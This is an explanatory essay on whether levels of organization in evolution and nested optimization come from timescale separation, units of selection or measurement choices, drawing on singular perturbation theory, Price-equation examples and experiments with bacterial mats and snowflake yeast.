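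Another of Berglund's examples shows how closely a fast variable can follow a slow target. The variable $x$ obeys $\varepsilon\,dx/dt=-x+\sin t$, where $\sin t$ is the target. Once $x$ has settled, it oscillates as the target does, but with the amplitude multiplied by $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$ and a delay of about ε. At ε = 0.07, the amplitude shrinks by only 0.2%. This is the ecologists' filtering formula, applied here to a slow signal and a fast component.

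For the wasps, $y$ could be the genetic makeup of a lineage and $x$ a female's preference between yellow and blue. Her genes and surroundings determine the preference she settles on, and selection acts on the eggs she lays as a result. If she settles early in life, the order in which she met her first few surfaces makes little difference to selection. If learning takes up most of her life, selection also acts on her early mistakes, so her final preference alone doesn't predict how the genes will change.

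### Averaging over a noisy fast process

A wasp that has learned to prefer yellow may still choose blue from time to time. Her behaviour never settles at one value, but it can settle statistically, so that the share of time she spends on each colour stops changing. The theory of averaging handles this case. It holds $y$ constant, finds the distribution $p_y(x)$ into which the fast process settles, and replaces $g$ with its average over that distribution:

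$$\frac{dy}{dt}=\int g(x,y)\,p_y(x)\,dx$$

The average effect of $x$ can differ from the effect of its average value. Suppose noise scatters $x$ around $y$ with variance $\sigma^2$. If $dy/dt=-x$, the average rate of change is $-y$, as it would be without noise. If $dy/dt=-x^2$, the average rate is $-(y^2+\sigma^2)$, so it also depends on the size of the fluctuations. Likewise, if a wasp gains less from each additional host than from the one before, an erratic forager will tend to leave fewer offspring than a steady one that finds the same number of hosts on average.

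*A Multiscale Consensus-Based Algorithm for Multi-Level Optimization* (Herty, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies averaging directly to nested optimizers. In one example, a manufacturer chooses prices and production levels, knowing that a distributor will respond with the best orders and delivery routes for those choices. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions to the upper problem (the manufacturer's) and gives each candidate its own population of candidate solutions to the lower problem (the distributor's). Each population drifts, with some randomness, towards an average of its members that gives more weight to the better ones. The lower populations move faster by a factor of 1/ε, so each upper candidate barely moves while its lower population reaches a steady distribution.

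The first version of the algorithm did not meet the conditions of the recent averaging theorems that Herty and colleagues knew of, so they had to limit the size of the moves, stop the noise from vanishing and adjust the pull towards the weighted average. The last change guaranteed "recurrence", which roughly means that the process keeps returning to a bounded region, so that it has one steady distribution. They then proved that the modified algorithm approaches the averaged model as ε goes to zero. The gap between timescales therefore did not by itself justify reducing the algorithm to the averaged model, even though the system was built with two timescales.

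Averaging also suits inner loops that keep restarting. Each new wasp starts learning from scratch, as does a language model in each new conversation, so the fast variable may never run long enough to settle. If the slow variable changes little over many such episodes, it responds to their average effect, including the early, unsettled part of each episode.

### Where the reduction fails

A change to the fast equation of the earlier example is enough to break the link between a slow state and a single fast one. Van der Pol's equation, a classic model of an oscillating electrical circuit, takes this form in Berglund's notes:

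$$\varepsilon\,\frac{dx}{dt}=y+x-\frac{x^3}{3},\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=-x$$

At $y=0$ the fast subsystem has stable equilibria at $x=1.73$ and $x=-1.73$, with an unstable one at $x=0$. The slow variable $y$ falls when $x$ is near the upper stable state and rises when $x$ is near the lower one, so knowing $y$ alone doesn't tell us which way it will move. We can still write a separate reduced model for each stable state, but we have to keep track of which state the system is in, and that depends on its history.

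The same system also has folds, where a stable equilibrium merges with an unstable one and both disappear. On the upper branch, $y$ falls slowly until it reaches −2/3, where the stable state at $x=1$ vanishes and $x$ jumps to about −2. Then $y$ rises slowly until it reaches 2/3, where $x$ jumps from −1 back up to about 2. For very small ε, each slow stretch takes about 0.81 time units and each jump takes almost no time.

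The fast variable also becomes slow near a fold. Small deviations from the stable state shrink at the rate $(x^2-1)/\varepsilon$, which is $3/\varepsilon$ at $x=2$ but zero at $x=1$. The two timescales are therefore no longer separated at the fold, however small ε is. Away from the folds the reduced model works well, so a system can have clear levels for most of its cycle and lose them briefly at each jump.

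An equilibrium can also lose its stability without disappearing. In an example of Berglund's, $y$ rises steadily and the fast equilibrium becomes unstable when $y$ passes zero. A system that starts at $y=-1$ still stays near the equilibrium until $y$ is close to +1. During the stable period it gets so close to the equilibrium that any deviation then takes about as long to grow to a noticeable size. The delay depends on where $y$ started, so the current value of $y$ isn't enough to predict when the system will leave.

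Long memory is harder to detect, because a process can fluctuate quickly while past events keep affecting it for a long time. A wasp's choices may vary from minute to minute while an early experience biases them for the rest of her life. Sometimes the memory can be treated as a slow variable of its own, which adds a level. That doesn't work if the memory has no typical decay time. If correlations fade in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{time}}$, for example, averaging over a period 100 times as long reduces the typical error about threefold, compared with tenfold when correlations fade quickly. The slow variable may then change before the average becomes reliable.

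### Haken's slaving principle

Tikhonov's theorem takes the gap between timescales as given. The physicist Hermann Haken described a situation in which one arises. His theory of self-organization, which he called synergetics, deals with systems near the point where a steady state becomes unstable. A simple version has two modes, or patterns of activity, with amplitudes $u$ and $s$:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\lambda u-us,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=-\gamma s+u^2$$

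Near the point of instability, λ is close to zero, so $u$ changes slowly, while $s$ responds quickly because it is damped at rate γ. Setting $ds/dt$ to zero gives $s=u^2/\gamma$, and therefore $du/dt=\lambda u-u^3/\gamma$. Haken called the slow amplitude an order parameter and said it "slaves" the fast one. With λ = 0.01 and γ = 1, $u$ settles at 0.1. After a small disturbance, it returns at a rate of about 0.02, while $s$ adjusts at a rate of about 1.

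In a laser, the order parameter is the strength of the light field, and the atoms quickly adjust to it. "Slaving" is only a metaphor, since the fast mode also limits the slow one. Without the term $-us$, $u$ would grow without bound.

The principle assumes that the system is close to an instability, with only a few modes losing stability and the others still strongly damped. If λ grows until it is comparable to γ, the elimination fails. To apply the principle to evolution and learning, one would have to show that they operate near an instability, and a large difference in their speeds doesn't show that.

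### Lifetimes and lineages

*A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* (Friston, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) applies a separation of timescales to biology and compares it to Haken's division into fast, stable modes and slow, unstable ones. The fast, phenotypic process is the development, learning and behaviour of one organism. The slow, phylogenetic process is the change of genotypes over generations, on a timescale where a lifetime is an instant.

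The link between the two scales is a quantity called action, which adds up over a lifetime how improbable an organism's path is, given its genotype:

$$\mathcal{A}=\int \mathcal{L}\,dt$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is low while the organism stays in states typical of its kind, such as a normal body temperature, and high when it leaves them. Fitness is the negative of the action, which is the total of $\mathcal{L}$ over the organism's life. Genotypes then move noisily towards higher fitness, while also circulating in a way that leaves their probability unchanged. The details of a life therefore affect evolution only through this total, much as a fast process affects a slow one through its average.

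In a preprint of the work, Friston and colleagues describe bacteria that encounter a new antibiotic. The drug damages their cell walls, which pushes them off their usual path. Over generations, gene frequencies change until the typical bacterium makes more of an enzyme that breaks down the drug. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this reframes a familiar explanation of resistance, but argue that different choices of $\mathcal{L}$ would lead to different predictions on both timescales.

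The account makes strong assumptions. It assumes a boundary of sensory and active states between each organism and its surroundings, and a steady state on both scales. The evolutionary steady state must last long enough for evolution to matter, but not so long that the environment changes much. The central result also requires the probability of a genotype to be proportional to the probability of the life it leads to. Friston and colleagues call this plausible but do not examine when it holds.

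They also build in the timescale gap rather than deriving it, using a mathematical operation that keeps only what stays constant, or nearly so, during a lifetime. They add that this step alone would yield fast and slow coordinates but no individuals or populations, so a second operation groups variables by which ones influence each other. By their account, a difference in rates does not identify the organisms or populations that make up a level.

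Their numerical test simulated a single nerve cell with 20 synapses, the contacts through which it receives signals. During each "lifetime" the cell adjusted the sensitivity of its synapses, and between lifetimes a selection rule moved synapses that did not help the cell predict its inputs. The cell's predictions improved over 64 rounds. This shows that the two processes can work together when a programmer sets their timescales, but the test is weak evidence about evolution because nothing in the simulation reproduced.

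Friston and colleagues also list cases that strain their assumptions, including the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. An electrical intervention can turn a one-headed worm into a two-headed one without altering its genes. The change appears to be permanent unless another electrical intervention reverses it. As in van der Pol's equation, one slow state is compatible with two stable fast ones, so we can't infer the number of heads from the genes alone.

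## The view that levels are set by units of selection

Biologists who study natural selection usually identify levels by what selection acts on, and treat speed as secondary. On their view, a level exists wherever there are units of selection. Both an RNA molecule that copies itself in a minute and a species that lasts a million years can be such units.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known statement of what makes something a unit of selection is the one that Lewontin (1970) gave in *The Units of Selection*:

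- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Fitness is heritable, so the offspring of parents that contribute more to later generations tend to contribute more themselves.

Lewontin pointed out that the conditions require no particular mechanism of inheritance and apply to molecules, cells, populations and species as well as to organisms. He described test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. When the mixture contained an inhibitor, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Natural selection could therefore favour the mutant in a mixture without cells.

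Two levels of selection can even run at the same speed. In the evening primrose *Oenothera*, pollen carrying one version of a gene has a 2.7-to-1 advantage over pollen carrying the other. Unopposed, this advantage would cut the losing version's frequency tenfold in about 2.3 generations. Lewontin counted this as selection on pollen, separate from selection on plants, although the two alternate in one life cycle and so have the same cycle time. A defender of the timescale view could reply that pollen grains compete only briefly, while a plant may live for a year or more. The two levels differ in speed if speed means how long each round of competition lasts, but not if it means how often the rounds recur.

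Speed does affect how strong selection is. Lewontin relied on a theorem of the geneticist R. A. Fisher, which holds only under simplifying assumptions:

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\operatorname{Var}(W)$$

$W$ on the left is the average fitness of the population, and $\operatorname{Var}(W)$ is the variance in fitness among its units. Fitness here is a rate of increase per unit of time, so selection is weak among units that are rarely born and rarely die. Suppose the best groups leave 10% more daughter groups than the others, but take 100 individual generations to do so. Their advantage is about 0.1% per individual generation. A selfish type with a 1% advantage per generation inside the groups would be under selection ten times as strong.

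On the timescale view, a wide gap in speed between two levels makes them more distinct, but by Lewontin's reasoning it tends to make selection at the upper level weak. He also thought populations pass on their character less faithfully than organisms do, because their members keep mixing. He expected selection among populations to work best in colonizing species, where a population lasts about as long as an individual and a few founders start each new population.

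Lewontin's two documented cases fit this expectation. One is the *t* gene in house mice. In males with one copy, about 85% of the effective sperm carry the gene, so selection among sperm spreads it, but males with two copies are sterile. Mice live in very small breeding groups, and a group whose only males are sterile dies out, along with its copies of *t*. Lewontin judged that selection was about equally powerful at all three levels: sperm, individual males and breeding groups.

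The other case is the myxoma virus, which people released in Australia to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Researchers later found that virus collected in the wild was milder in laboratory rabbits. Lewontin treated each rabbit as a separate population of viruses. Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits and don't bite dead ones, so a virus population that kills its host quickly has little time to spread. He predicted that a flea able to carry the virus away from dead rabbits would stop the trend toward milder virus.

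The three conditions may be too easy to meet. In an example from Bourrat's *Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* (2021), zebras live in herds, and each zebra leaves as many offspring as it has stripes. The zebras meet the conditions, and so do their cells, because all the cells of a zebra share its genes and its success. The herds meet them too, because a herd with many stripes gives rise to more herds, and these have more stripes than other new herds. Most biologists would nevertheless say that selection acts on the zebras. The philosopher David Hull proposed a stricter idea, the "interactor". *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes differences in replication. A zebra fits this description better than a loose herd does. If no such restriction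 works, the choice of level may be an artefact of how the observer describes the population.

Nested optimizers have fewer levels on the selection view than on the timescale view. Wasps are units of selection, but a wasp's learning is one of her traits and doesn't add a level unless, as Skinner thought, her behaviours themselves vary and get selected. Gradient descent ordinarily involves no population or reproduction, so it doesn't add a level either. The Quake system has a better claim to an added level, because its agents varied, passed on their settings when copied, and replaced one another.

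### Two meanings of group fitness

In 1988, John Damuth and Lorraine Heisler distinguished two meanings of "group fitness". In multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), a group's fitness is the total or average number of offspring its members leave, and biologists track how common each kind of individual becomes. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a group's fitness is the number of daughter groups it founds, and biologists track how common each kind of group becomes.

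A herd whose members raise 80 young has high MLS1 fitness, but if all 80 join existing herds, its MLS2 fitness is zero because it has founded no new herd. Groups are units of selection in their own right only under MLS2, where they have offspring of their own. Bourrat doubts that the distinction between MLS1 and MLS2 has helped, and argues that it conflates several different problems.

### The multilevel Price equation

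In the early 1970s, George Price found a formula that splits evolutionary change into a part due to selection between groups and a part due to selection within them. For groups of equal size whose members pass on their type unchanged, it is

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar p=\operatorname{Cov}(W_k,P_k)+\operatorname{mean}_k\big[\operatorname{Cov}_k(w,p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and $w$ is an individual's number of offspring. $P_k$ and $W_k$ are the averages of $p$ and $w$ in group $k$. On the left, $\bar w$ is the average of $w$ over the whole population, and $\Delta\bar p$ is the change in the share of cooperators. The first term on the right is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member. The second is negative when cooperators leave fewer offspring than defectors in the same group.

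In two groups of ten, everyone would have one offspring if nobody cooperated. Each cooperator gives up one offspring and creates a benefit worth five offspring, which all ten members of its group share equally.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Defectors | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring per defector | 5 | 2 | |
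| Cooperators in the next generation | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Defectors in the next generation | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Cooperators' share before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators' share after | 76% | 11% | 57% |

The overall share of cooperators rises even though their share falls within each group, because group A grows so much faster. The groups' average fitnesses are 4.2 and 1.8, which are 1.2 above and below the overall average of 3. Their shares of cooperators are 0.3 above and below the average share, so the between-group term is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. Within each group, a cooperator has one fewer offspring than a defector, and the variance in type is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing the sum of the two terms, 0.20, by the average fitness of 3 gives a rise of 0.067 in the overall share of cooperators, from 50% to just under 57%.

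Biologists sometimes look only at the positive term. *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* criticizes work in microbiology that explains cooperation by the success of cooperative groups but neglects selection against costly traits within each group.

### A rival way to divide the change

The Price equation is not the only way to assign the total to levels. Contextual analysis, which Heisler and Damuth brought into evolutionary biology in 1987, fits a regression that predicts each individual's fitness from its own type and the composition of its group:

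$$w=\alpha+\beta_1\,p+\beta_2\,P_k$$

Contextual analysis attributes $\beta_1\operatorname{Var}(p)$ to individual selection and $\beta_2\operatorname{Var}(P_k)$ to group selection. In the example, $\beta_1=-1$, $\beta_2=5$, the variance among individuals is 0.25 and the variance among group averages is 0.09. Individual selection therefore contributes −0.25 and group selection +0.45, which also add up to 0.20.

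The two methods disagree more seriously in other cases. In one, the two groups are the same as before, but $p$ marks a trait such as running speed, which doubles an individual's offspring from one to two and has no effect on its neighbours. Group A now does better only because it contains more fast runners. In another, fast runners still have twice as many offspring as slow ones in their own group, but each group has room for exactly ten offspring.

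| Case | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors | +0.36 | −0.16 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Fitness depends only on one's own type | +0.09 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Every group has ten offspring | 0 | +0.11 | −0.06 | +0.17 |

In the middle row, the Price equation gives a positive group term even though it makes no difference to any individual which group it lives in. Contextual analysis handles this case better. In the bottom row, all the groups do equally well, but contextual analysis still detects group selection because a fast runner has fewer offspring when its neighbours are also fast. Many biologists would call that competition among individuals. Each method agrees with ordinary judgement in only one of these cases, so neither can serve by itself as a test of whether a level is present.

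### How long groups stay together

Neither formula contains a timescale, since both describe one round of reproduction. Rates matter once the process repeats. If the two groups of cooperators and defectors keep growing under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 57%, 63% and 64% over three generations, then falls to 60%, 53% and 45% over the next three. Group A still outgrows group B, but by then defectors have taken over much of group A, and group B has almost no cooperators left to lose.

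Breaking up the groups each generation doesn't necessarily help cooperators. When half the population cooperates, random groups of ten are usually too similar for selection between groups to outweigh selection within them. The between-group term averages only 0.10, against −0.225 within groups, so cooperators decline at once. Cooperation lasts only if new groups form often enough to keep defectors from taking over, and if cooperators mostly end up with other cooperators.

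Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, built a model of groups that do this by splitting. At each step, the model picks one individual to reproduce, with a higher chance for those with higher payoffs. The offspring normally joins its parent's group. When a group exceeds its maximum size $N$, it splits in two with a small probability $q$, and a random group elsewhere disappears. Otherwise, one random member of the full group dies. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give its group-mates a benefit $b$, and an offspring migrates to another group with probability $\lambda$. With $n$ groups, large $N$ and $n$, and small differences in fitness, selection favours cooperators if

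$$\frac{b}{c}>1+\frac{N}{n}+\frac{\lambda}{q}$$

With 40 groups of up to 20 members each and no migration, the benefit has to exceed 1.5 times the cost. With only 20 groups, it has to exceed twice the cost. The ratio $\lambda/q$ is roughly the number of migrants a group produces between splits. One migrant per split raises the threshold for 40 groups from 1.5 to 2.5 times the cost.

Without migration, the condition does not depend on the rate of splitting. Making splits ten times rarer widens the gap between the rates of individual and group reproduction and slows the takeover, but it does not change the threshold. If offspring migrate at a fixed rate, rarer splits make cooperation harder. With $\lambda$ at 0.00001, cutting $q$ from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raises $\lambda/q$ from 0.1 to 1, and the threshold from 1.6 to 2.5. The important comparison is therefore between splitting and migration,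 both of which are slow.

The timescale gap does matter to the derivation. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, point out that Traulsen and Nowak assume splitting and migration to be so rare that every group is at full size and contains a single type by the time either happens. The chance that one cooperator takes over the population is then the chance that its descendants take over their own group, multiplied by the chance that this group's descendants then replace all the other groups. This is a fast–slow reduction like those of singular perturbation theory, with a fast variable that has two resting states, all cooperators or all defectors.

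Splits must be rare enough that a group usually comes to contain only one type before it splits. When types have equal fitness and a single mutant's descendants take over a group of $N$, the takeover requires on average $N(N-1)$ births in that group, which is 380 for a group of 20. A full group splits after about $1/q$ births. With $q=0.01$, a group of 20 would typically split after about 100 births, while still mixed, so the assumption fails. With $q=0.0001$, it has about 10,000 births to become uniform, and the approximation is reasonable.

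Lehmann and colleagues drop the assumption in their second model. All adults reproduce at the same time and then die, and groups divide in every generation, so group reproduction is as frequent as individual reproduction. Cooperation spreads under nearly the same condition, with $\lambda/q$ replaced by $2N\mu$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of adults that migrate. For 40 groups of 20 and 1% migration, the threshold is 1.9. The result still requires migration to be rare, but it shows that a gap in frequency between individual and group reproduction simplifies the mathematics here and does not cause cooperation.

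They also dispute that the model shows a separate process of group selection. They derive all of its results from kin selection, in which genes for helping spread because those helped tend to carry the same genes. In Traulsen and Nowak's limit, all members of a group descend from one recent ancestor, so they are as closely related as possible. If the same mathematics supports either description, the success of a group-selection model does not establish that groups are a level.

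Both models also make it easy for group selection to have an effect. *The cancellation effect at the group level* notes that the existing group-selection models let every group compete equally with every other. If groups mostly compete with their neighbours, and cooperative groups tend to be neighbours, cooperative groups lose much of their advantage.

### Transitions in individuality

In these models, the modeler sets the boundaries of the groups in advance. The groups in Traulsen and Nowak's model split because the rules require it. Biologists who want to know how levels arise have to explain how real groups became able to split.

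*The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes a pattern in the history of life in which entities that could replicate independently became able to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. For example, genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Such a change is a transition in individuality, because formerly independent entities become parts of a new unit of selection.

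Richard Michod described the change as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the whole. In a simple version of his models, a cell's fitness is its survival multiplied by its fecundity, and a group's fitness is its members' average survival multiplied by their average fecundity. Two unspecialized cells that score 0.4 on both each have a fitness of 0.16, and so does the pair. If one cell instead scores 1 for survival and 0 for fecundity, and the other the reverse, each has a fitness of zero on its own, but the pair averages 0.5 on both and has a fitness of 0.25. Selection acts on the pair's fitness, which a biologist would miss by measuring the cells separately.

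In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), Samir Okasha linked the stages of a transition to two meanings of group fitness. Early in a transition, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its cells (MLS1). By the end, groups produce offspring groups, and their fitness is no longer just that average (MLS2).

Vanchurin and colleagues expect this account and the timescale view to agree, because they treat each major transition as adding both a new level of selection and a new timescale. Animals usually live much longer than their cells take to divide. But a cell has to be part of something that reproduces before that longer lifetime can become the generation time of a new unit, so the difference in timescale alone doesn't explain the transition.

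### Ecological scaffolding

Explaining group reproduction by selection among groups is circular, because such selection requires groups that already reproduce. *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) discusses a solution called ecological scaffolding, in which the environment at first supplies what the groups lack. If cells live in separate patches of food and periodically disperse to new ones, the patches make the groups discrete, dispersal gives them a form of reproduction, and new groups resemble their parent groups because their cells descend from them.

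An example shows the effect of the interval between dispersals. Suppose a single cell founds each patch. Fast cells double every hour and slow cells every two hours. A patch has enough food for 1,024 cells, and once the population reaches that number, it halves every two hours.

| Hours until dispersal | Cells in a patch of fast cells | Cells in a patch of slow cells |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 16 |
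| 15 | 181 | 181 |
| 20 | 32 | 1,024 |

If the wind scatters the cells after 8 hours, patches of fast cells produce 16 times as many colonists as patches of slow cells. If it scatters them after 20 hours, patches of slow cells produce 32 times as many as patches of fast cells. Fast cells would still outcompete slow cells inside any patch that contained both, so selection among patches opposes selection among cells in the 20-hour case.

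Timing has a more direct effect here than in the model of splitting groups, because it reverses the direction of selection. The direction depends on how the interval compares with the time the food takes to run out. A long interval isn't enough by itself to favor slow cells. If one fast cell and one slow cell founded every patch, the fast cells would eat most of the food, and waiting 20 hours wouldn't help the slow ones. Starting each patch from one cell prevents this by keeping the types apart.

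Such patches are not organisms, because the groups would vanish at once if the food were spread evenly and the cells could mix. Bourrat and colleagues use "endogenization" for the evolution of properties that let groups persist without the scaffold, such as a matrix that holds the cells together. The scaffold can also be alive. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes patches that range from physical structures to organisms that host symbionts. Lewontin's rabbits are living patches for the myxoma virus.

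This gives a test for experiments in which researchers impose a slow round of selection on groups of fast-growing microbes. If the groups keep reproducing as groups after the researchers stop intervening, the slow process has helped to produce a new unit of selection. Otherwise, it has selected among units that it supplied.

### Experiments on bacteria

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can form a mat on the surface of still broth, where oxygen is plentiful. Cells in the mat make a glue that holds it together. Mutants that make no glue save the resources needed to make it and multiply within the mat, but they weaken the mat and can cause it to collapse.

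In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) propagated lineages of such mats, selecting for the persistence of the whole mat. In one treatment, the cheating cells served as a primitive germ line. A mat had to produce cheats, which dispersed and then had to produce a new mat. In the other treatment, mats reproduced through their glue-making cells, and the researchers removed cheats. They replaced lineages that died out with copies of surviving ones.

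Over ten rounds of the two-phase life cycle, mats became better at producing new mats. The most successful lineage evolved a genetic switch that moved it fairly reliably between the mat and dispersing phases. The mats' fitness also became decoupled from the fitness of their cells. Neither the switch nor the decoupling appeared in the treatment that removed cheats, although it also selected for persistent mats. Hammerschmidt and colleagues suggest that competition among lineages lets mutations that are beneficial only over the whole life cycle outcompete mutations that disrupt it.

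Because the cells inherit the switch, it is good evidence that the slow process changed how the groups develop. But the experiment produced only part of a new unit, since the researchers still kept each lineage in its own vessel and decided when it dispersed.

In a follow-up experiment, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020, *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*) again required groups to go through a mat phase and a dispersal phase. Lineages never mixed in one treatment, while in the other, cells from different lineages competed intensely during dispersal. Mixing favoured traits that helped cells grow at the expense of traits that helped groups. Both treatments had a slow life cycle around fast cell division, so the difference in timescale cannot explain why the results differed. The outcome depended on whether the groups stayed discrete during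 dispersal.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey reported a longer experiment of this kind in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). Their *Pseudomonas* lineages had to mutate repeatedly between making and not making the cellulose that holds a mat together. A lineage that failed to produce the required type in time went extinct, and a successful one replaced it. One lineage evolved a hypermutable locus, a stretch of DNA that readily gains and loses a short repeated sequence, switching cellulose production on and off. The mutation rate there rose about 10,000-fold.

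Most cells gain nothing from an unstable gene, because a mutation that arrives too early puts a cell in the wrong state for its surroundings. The lineage benefits because it is more likely to contain a suitable mutant when conditions change. This is strong evidence that long-term selection can build something that short-term selection would not, but weaker evidence for a new level of organization. The lineages meet Lewontin's conditions because they varied, inherited their mutability and replaced one another, but the cells in a lineage are not parts of a cohesive body. The replacement of failed lineages also depended on the researchers.

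### Snowflake yeast

The yeast clusters in the snowflake-yeast experiment run by William Ratcliff's group come closest to a self-sustaining unit. The researchers grow yeast in shaken tubes, let it settle briefly each day, and transfer what reaches the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so mutations that stop daughter cells from separating after division soon spread. These mutations produce branching clusters that look like snowflakes. A cluster reproduces when a branch breaks off, and the fragment inherits its parent's genes because all its cells descend from the same line.

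In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), Bozdag and colleagues described populations that had gone through 600 daily rounds. In the lines that grew without using oxygen, clusters had become about 20,000 times larger, making them visible to the naked eye, and about 10,000 times tougher. Their cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled, so a cluster held together even after many of the bonds between its cells had broken. Tong and colleagues later found, in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025), that the yeast had duplicated its whole genome within the first 50 days and kept the extra copies for the next 950. Cells with duplicated genomes are larger and longer, which makes the clusters larger.

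The researchers select which clusters survive, but the clusters hold together and break apart on their own. By the test of endogenization, they are a better case for a new unit than the bacterial mats, although the pressure for ever larger clusters still comes from outside. Single-celled yeast might well outcompete the clusters if the daily settling stopped.

In the yeast, the imposed selection and the reproduction of clusters also have different timescales. Cells divide several times between rounds of settling, so the imposed selection is slower than cell division, though only by a small factor. But while the average cluster size stays constant, the number of clusters has to double as often as the number of cells. A new unit of selection can therefore reproduce at the same pace as its parts.

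## The view that levels depend on how the observer measures

Biologists who compare selection at two levels have to choose how long to measure it. They usually count an organism's offspring over one generation, but a species may last millions of years. Bourrat (2015), in *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, argues that this difference in timing makes one process of selection look like two. If he is right, the gap in timescale between organisms and species comes from how biologists measure selection and doesn't separate two levels in nature.

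### Why the periods must match

Bourrat treats fitness as an expected number of offspring. An organism with a 50% chance of no offspring, a 25% chance of one and a 25% chance of two has a fitness of 0.75. Biologists can't observe this number, so they estimate it from things they can count, such as births or extinctions.

Offspring counts can be a misleading measure of fitness. A mouse may have ten offspring in a generation and an elephant one, but this doesn't show that mice are fitter, because the two animals live in different conditions and an elephant's generation is much longer. Comparing two types of elephant raises the same problem if one mostly lives where food is plentiful. A fair comparison therefore needs a shared environment and, since conditions change over time, a shared period.

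From this Bourrat derives a test for whether selection acts at two levels in a population:

1. Measure the difference in reproductive success between two types of individual, in one environment and over one period.
2. Measure the same difference between the collectives that these individuals make up, in the same environment and over the same period.
3. Compare the signs of the two differences.

If the signs are opposite, Bourrat accepts that each level has its own process of selection. If the signs are the same, the test is inconclusive, because two processes could be acting in the same direction.

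### Sexual and asexual species

Sexual reproduction is a standard example of selection that seems to run in opposite directions. An asexual female produces only daughters, each of which can reproduce alone, while about half of a sexual female's offspring are males. So, other things being equal, asexual organisms multiply about twice as fast. But asexual species tend to go extinct sooner, and the usual explanation is that they adapt more slowly when conditions change.

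Okasha cited this contrast as a genuine case of selection among species. He relied on the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba's "acid test", which looks for selection among species that opposes selection among organisms. Bourrat (2015), in *Levels, Time and Fitness in Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, objects that Okasha's comparison changes both the level, from organisms to species, and the timescale, from one generation to perhaps millions of years.

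Two hypotheses could explain the reversal. One is that a single process of selection favours asexual reproduction while conditions are stable and sexual reproduction when they change. The other is that there are two processes, which would oppose each other even over the same period.

An invented example shows how a single process could produce the reversal. A population starts with equal numbers of sexual and asexual organisms, and the ratio of asexual to sexual organisms doubles each generation. After 20 generations, asexual organisms outnumber sexual ones by about a million to one. A new parasite then kills half the sexual organisms and all but one in ten million of the asexual ones, so sexual organisms now outnumber asexual ones by nearly five to one. An observer who counts organisms over one generation before the parasite arrives will say that selection favours asexual reproduction, and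 one who counts them over the whole period will say the opposite, even though both count organisms rather than species.

Bourrat gives two reasons for preferring the single process. First, long periods are more likely than short ones to include a change in conditions, so such a change could always explain the reversal, and one process is simpler than two. Second, species consist of organisms, and if both counts cover the same births and deaths, he finds it hard to see how they could point in opposite directions.

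The first reason shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it is correct. Bourrat concedes that nobody can in practice measure the fitness of a species over one generation, or of organisms over millions of years. He is confident that measurements at the two levels would agree if somebody could make them, but he has no data to support this prediction.

### What happens when the periods match

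The second reason is stronger, though part of its strength is just arithmetic. Bourrat imagines two types of multicellular organism. A cell of type A has a fitness of 2 per round of cell division and a cell of type B only 1.43, because more of B's early cells turn into body cells that can't divide. The extra body cells gather resources, so a B organism ends up with four offspring and an A organism with three. Selection seems to favour A among cells and B among organisms. Over a whole life cycle, however, Bourrat puts the fitness of the cells at 3 for A and 4 for B, the same as for the organisms. This is to be expected if every organism starts from one cell, because counting the cells that found new organisms is then the same as counting the organisms.

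Bourrat also objects that Michod's claim that fully specialized cells have a fitness of zero confuses the survival and reproduction of a cell with those of the organism. A germ cell may do nothing to keep the organism alive, but it must itself survive in order to reproduce. An extra body cell can lead to more cells in the next generation of organisms, which Bourrat counts as a form of reproduction. These specialized cells would have a fitness of zero if they lived alone, but they live as part of an organism.

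A simple relation shows how far the arithmetic goes. Suppose each type keeps to its own groups. Let $N$ be the number of individuals of one type, $G$ the number of groups they form and $s=N/G$ the average size of a group. Then between time 0 and time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{G_t}{G_0}=\ln\frac{N_t}{N_0}-\ln\frac{s_t}{s_0}$$

If group size stays within fixed limits, the last term stays small while the other two can keep growing. Over a long enough period, the number of groups and the number of individuals must therefore grow at the same average rate, as they do in the snowflake yeast. The type with the faster-growing population will also have the faster-growing number of groups.

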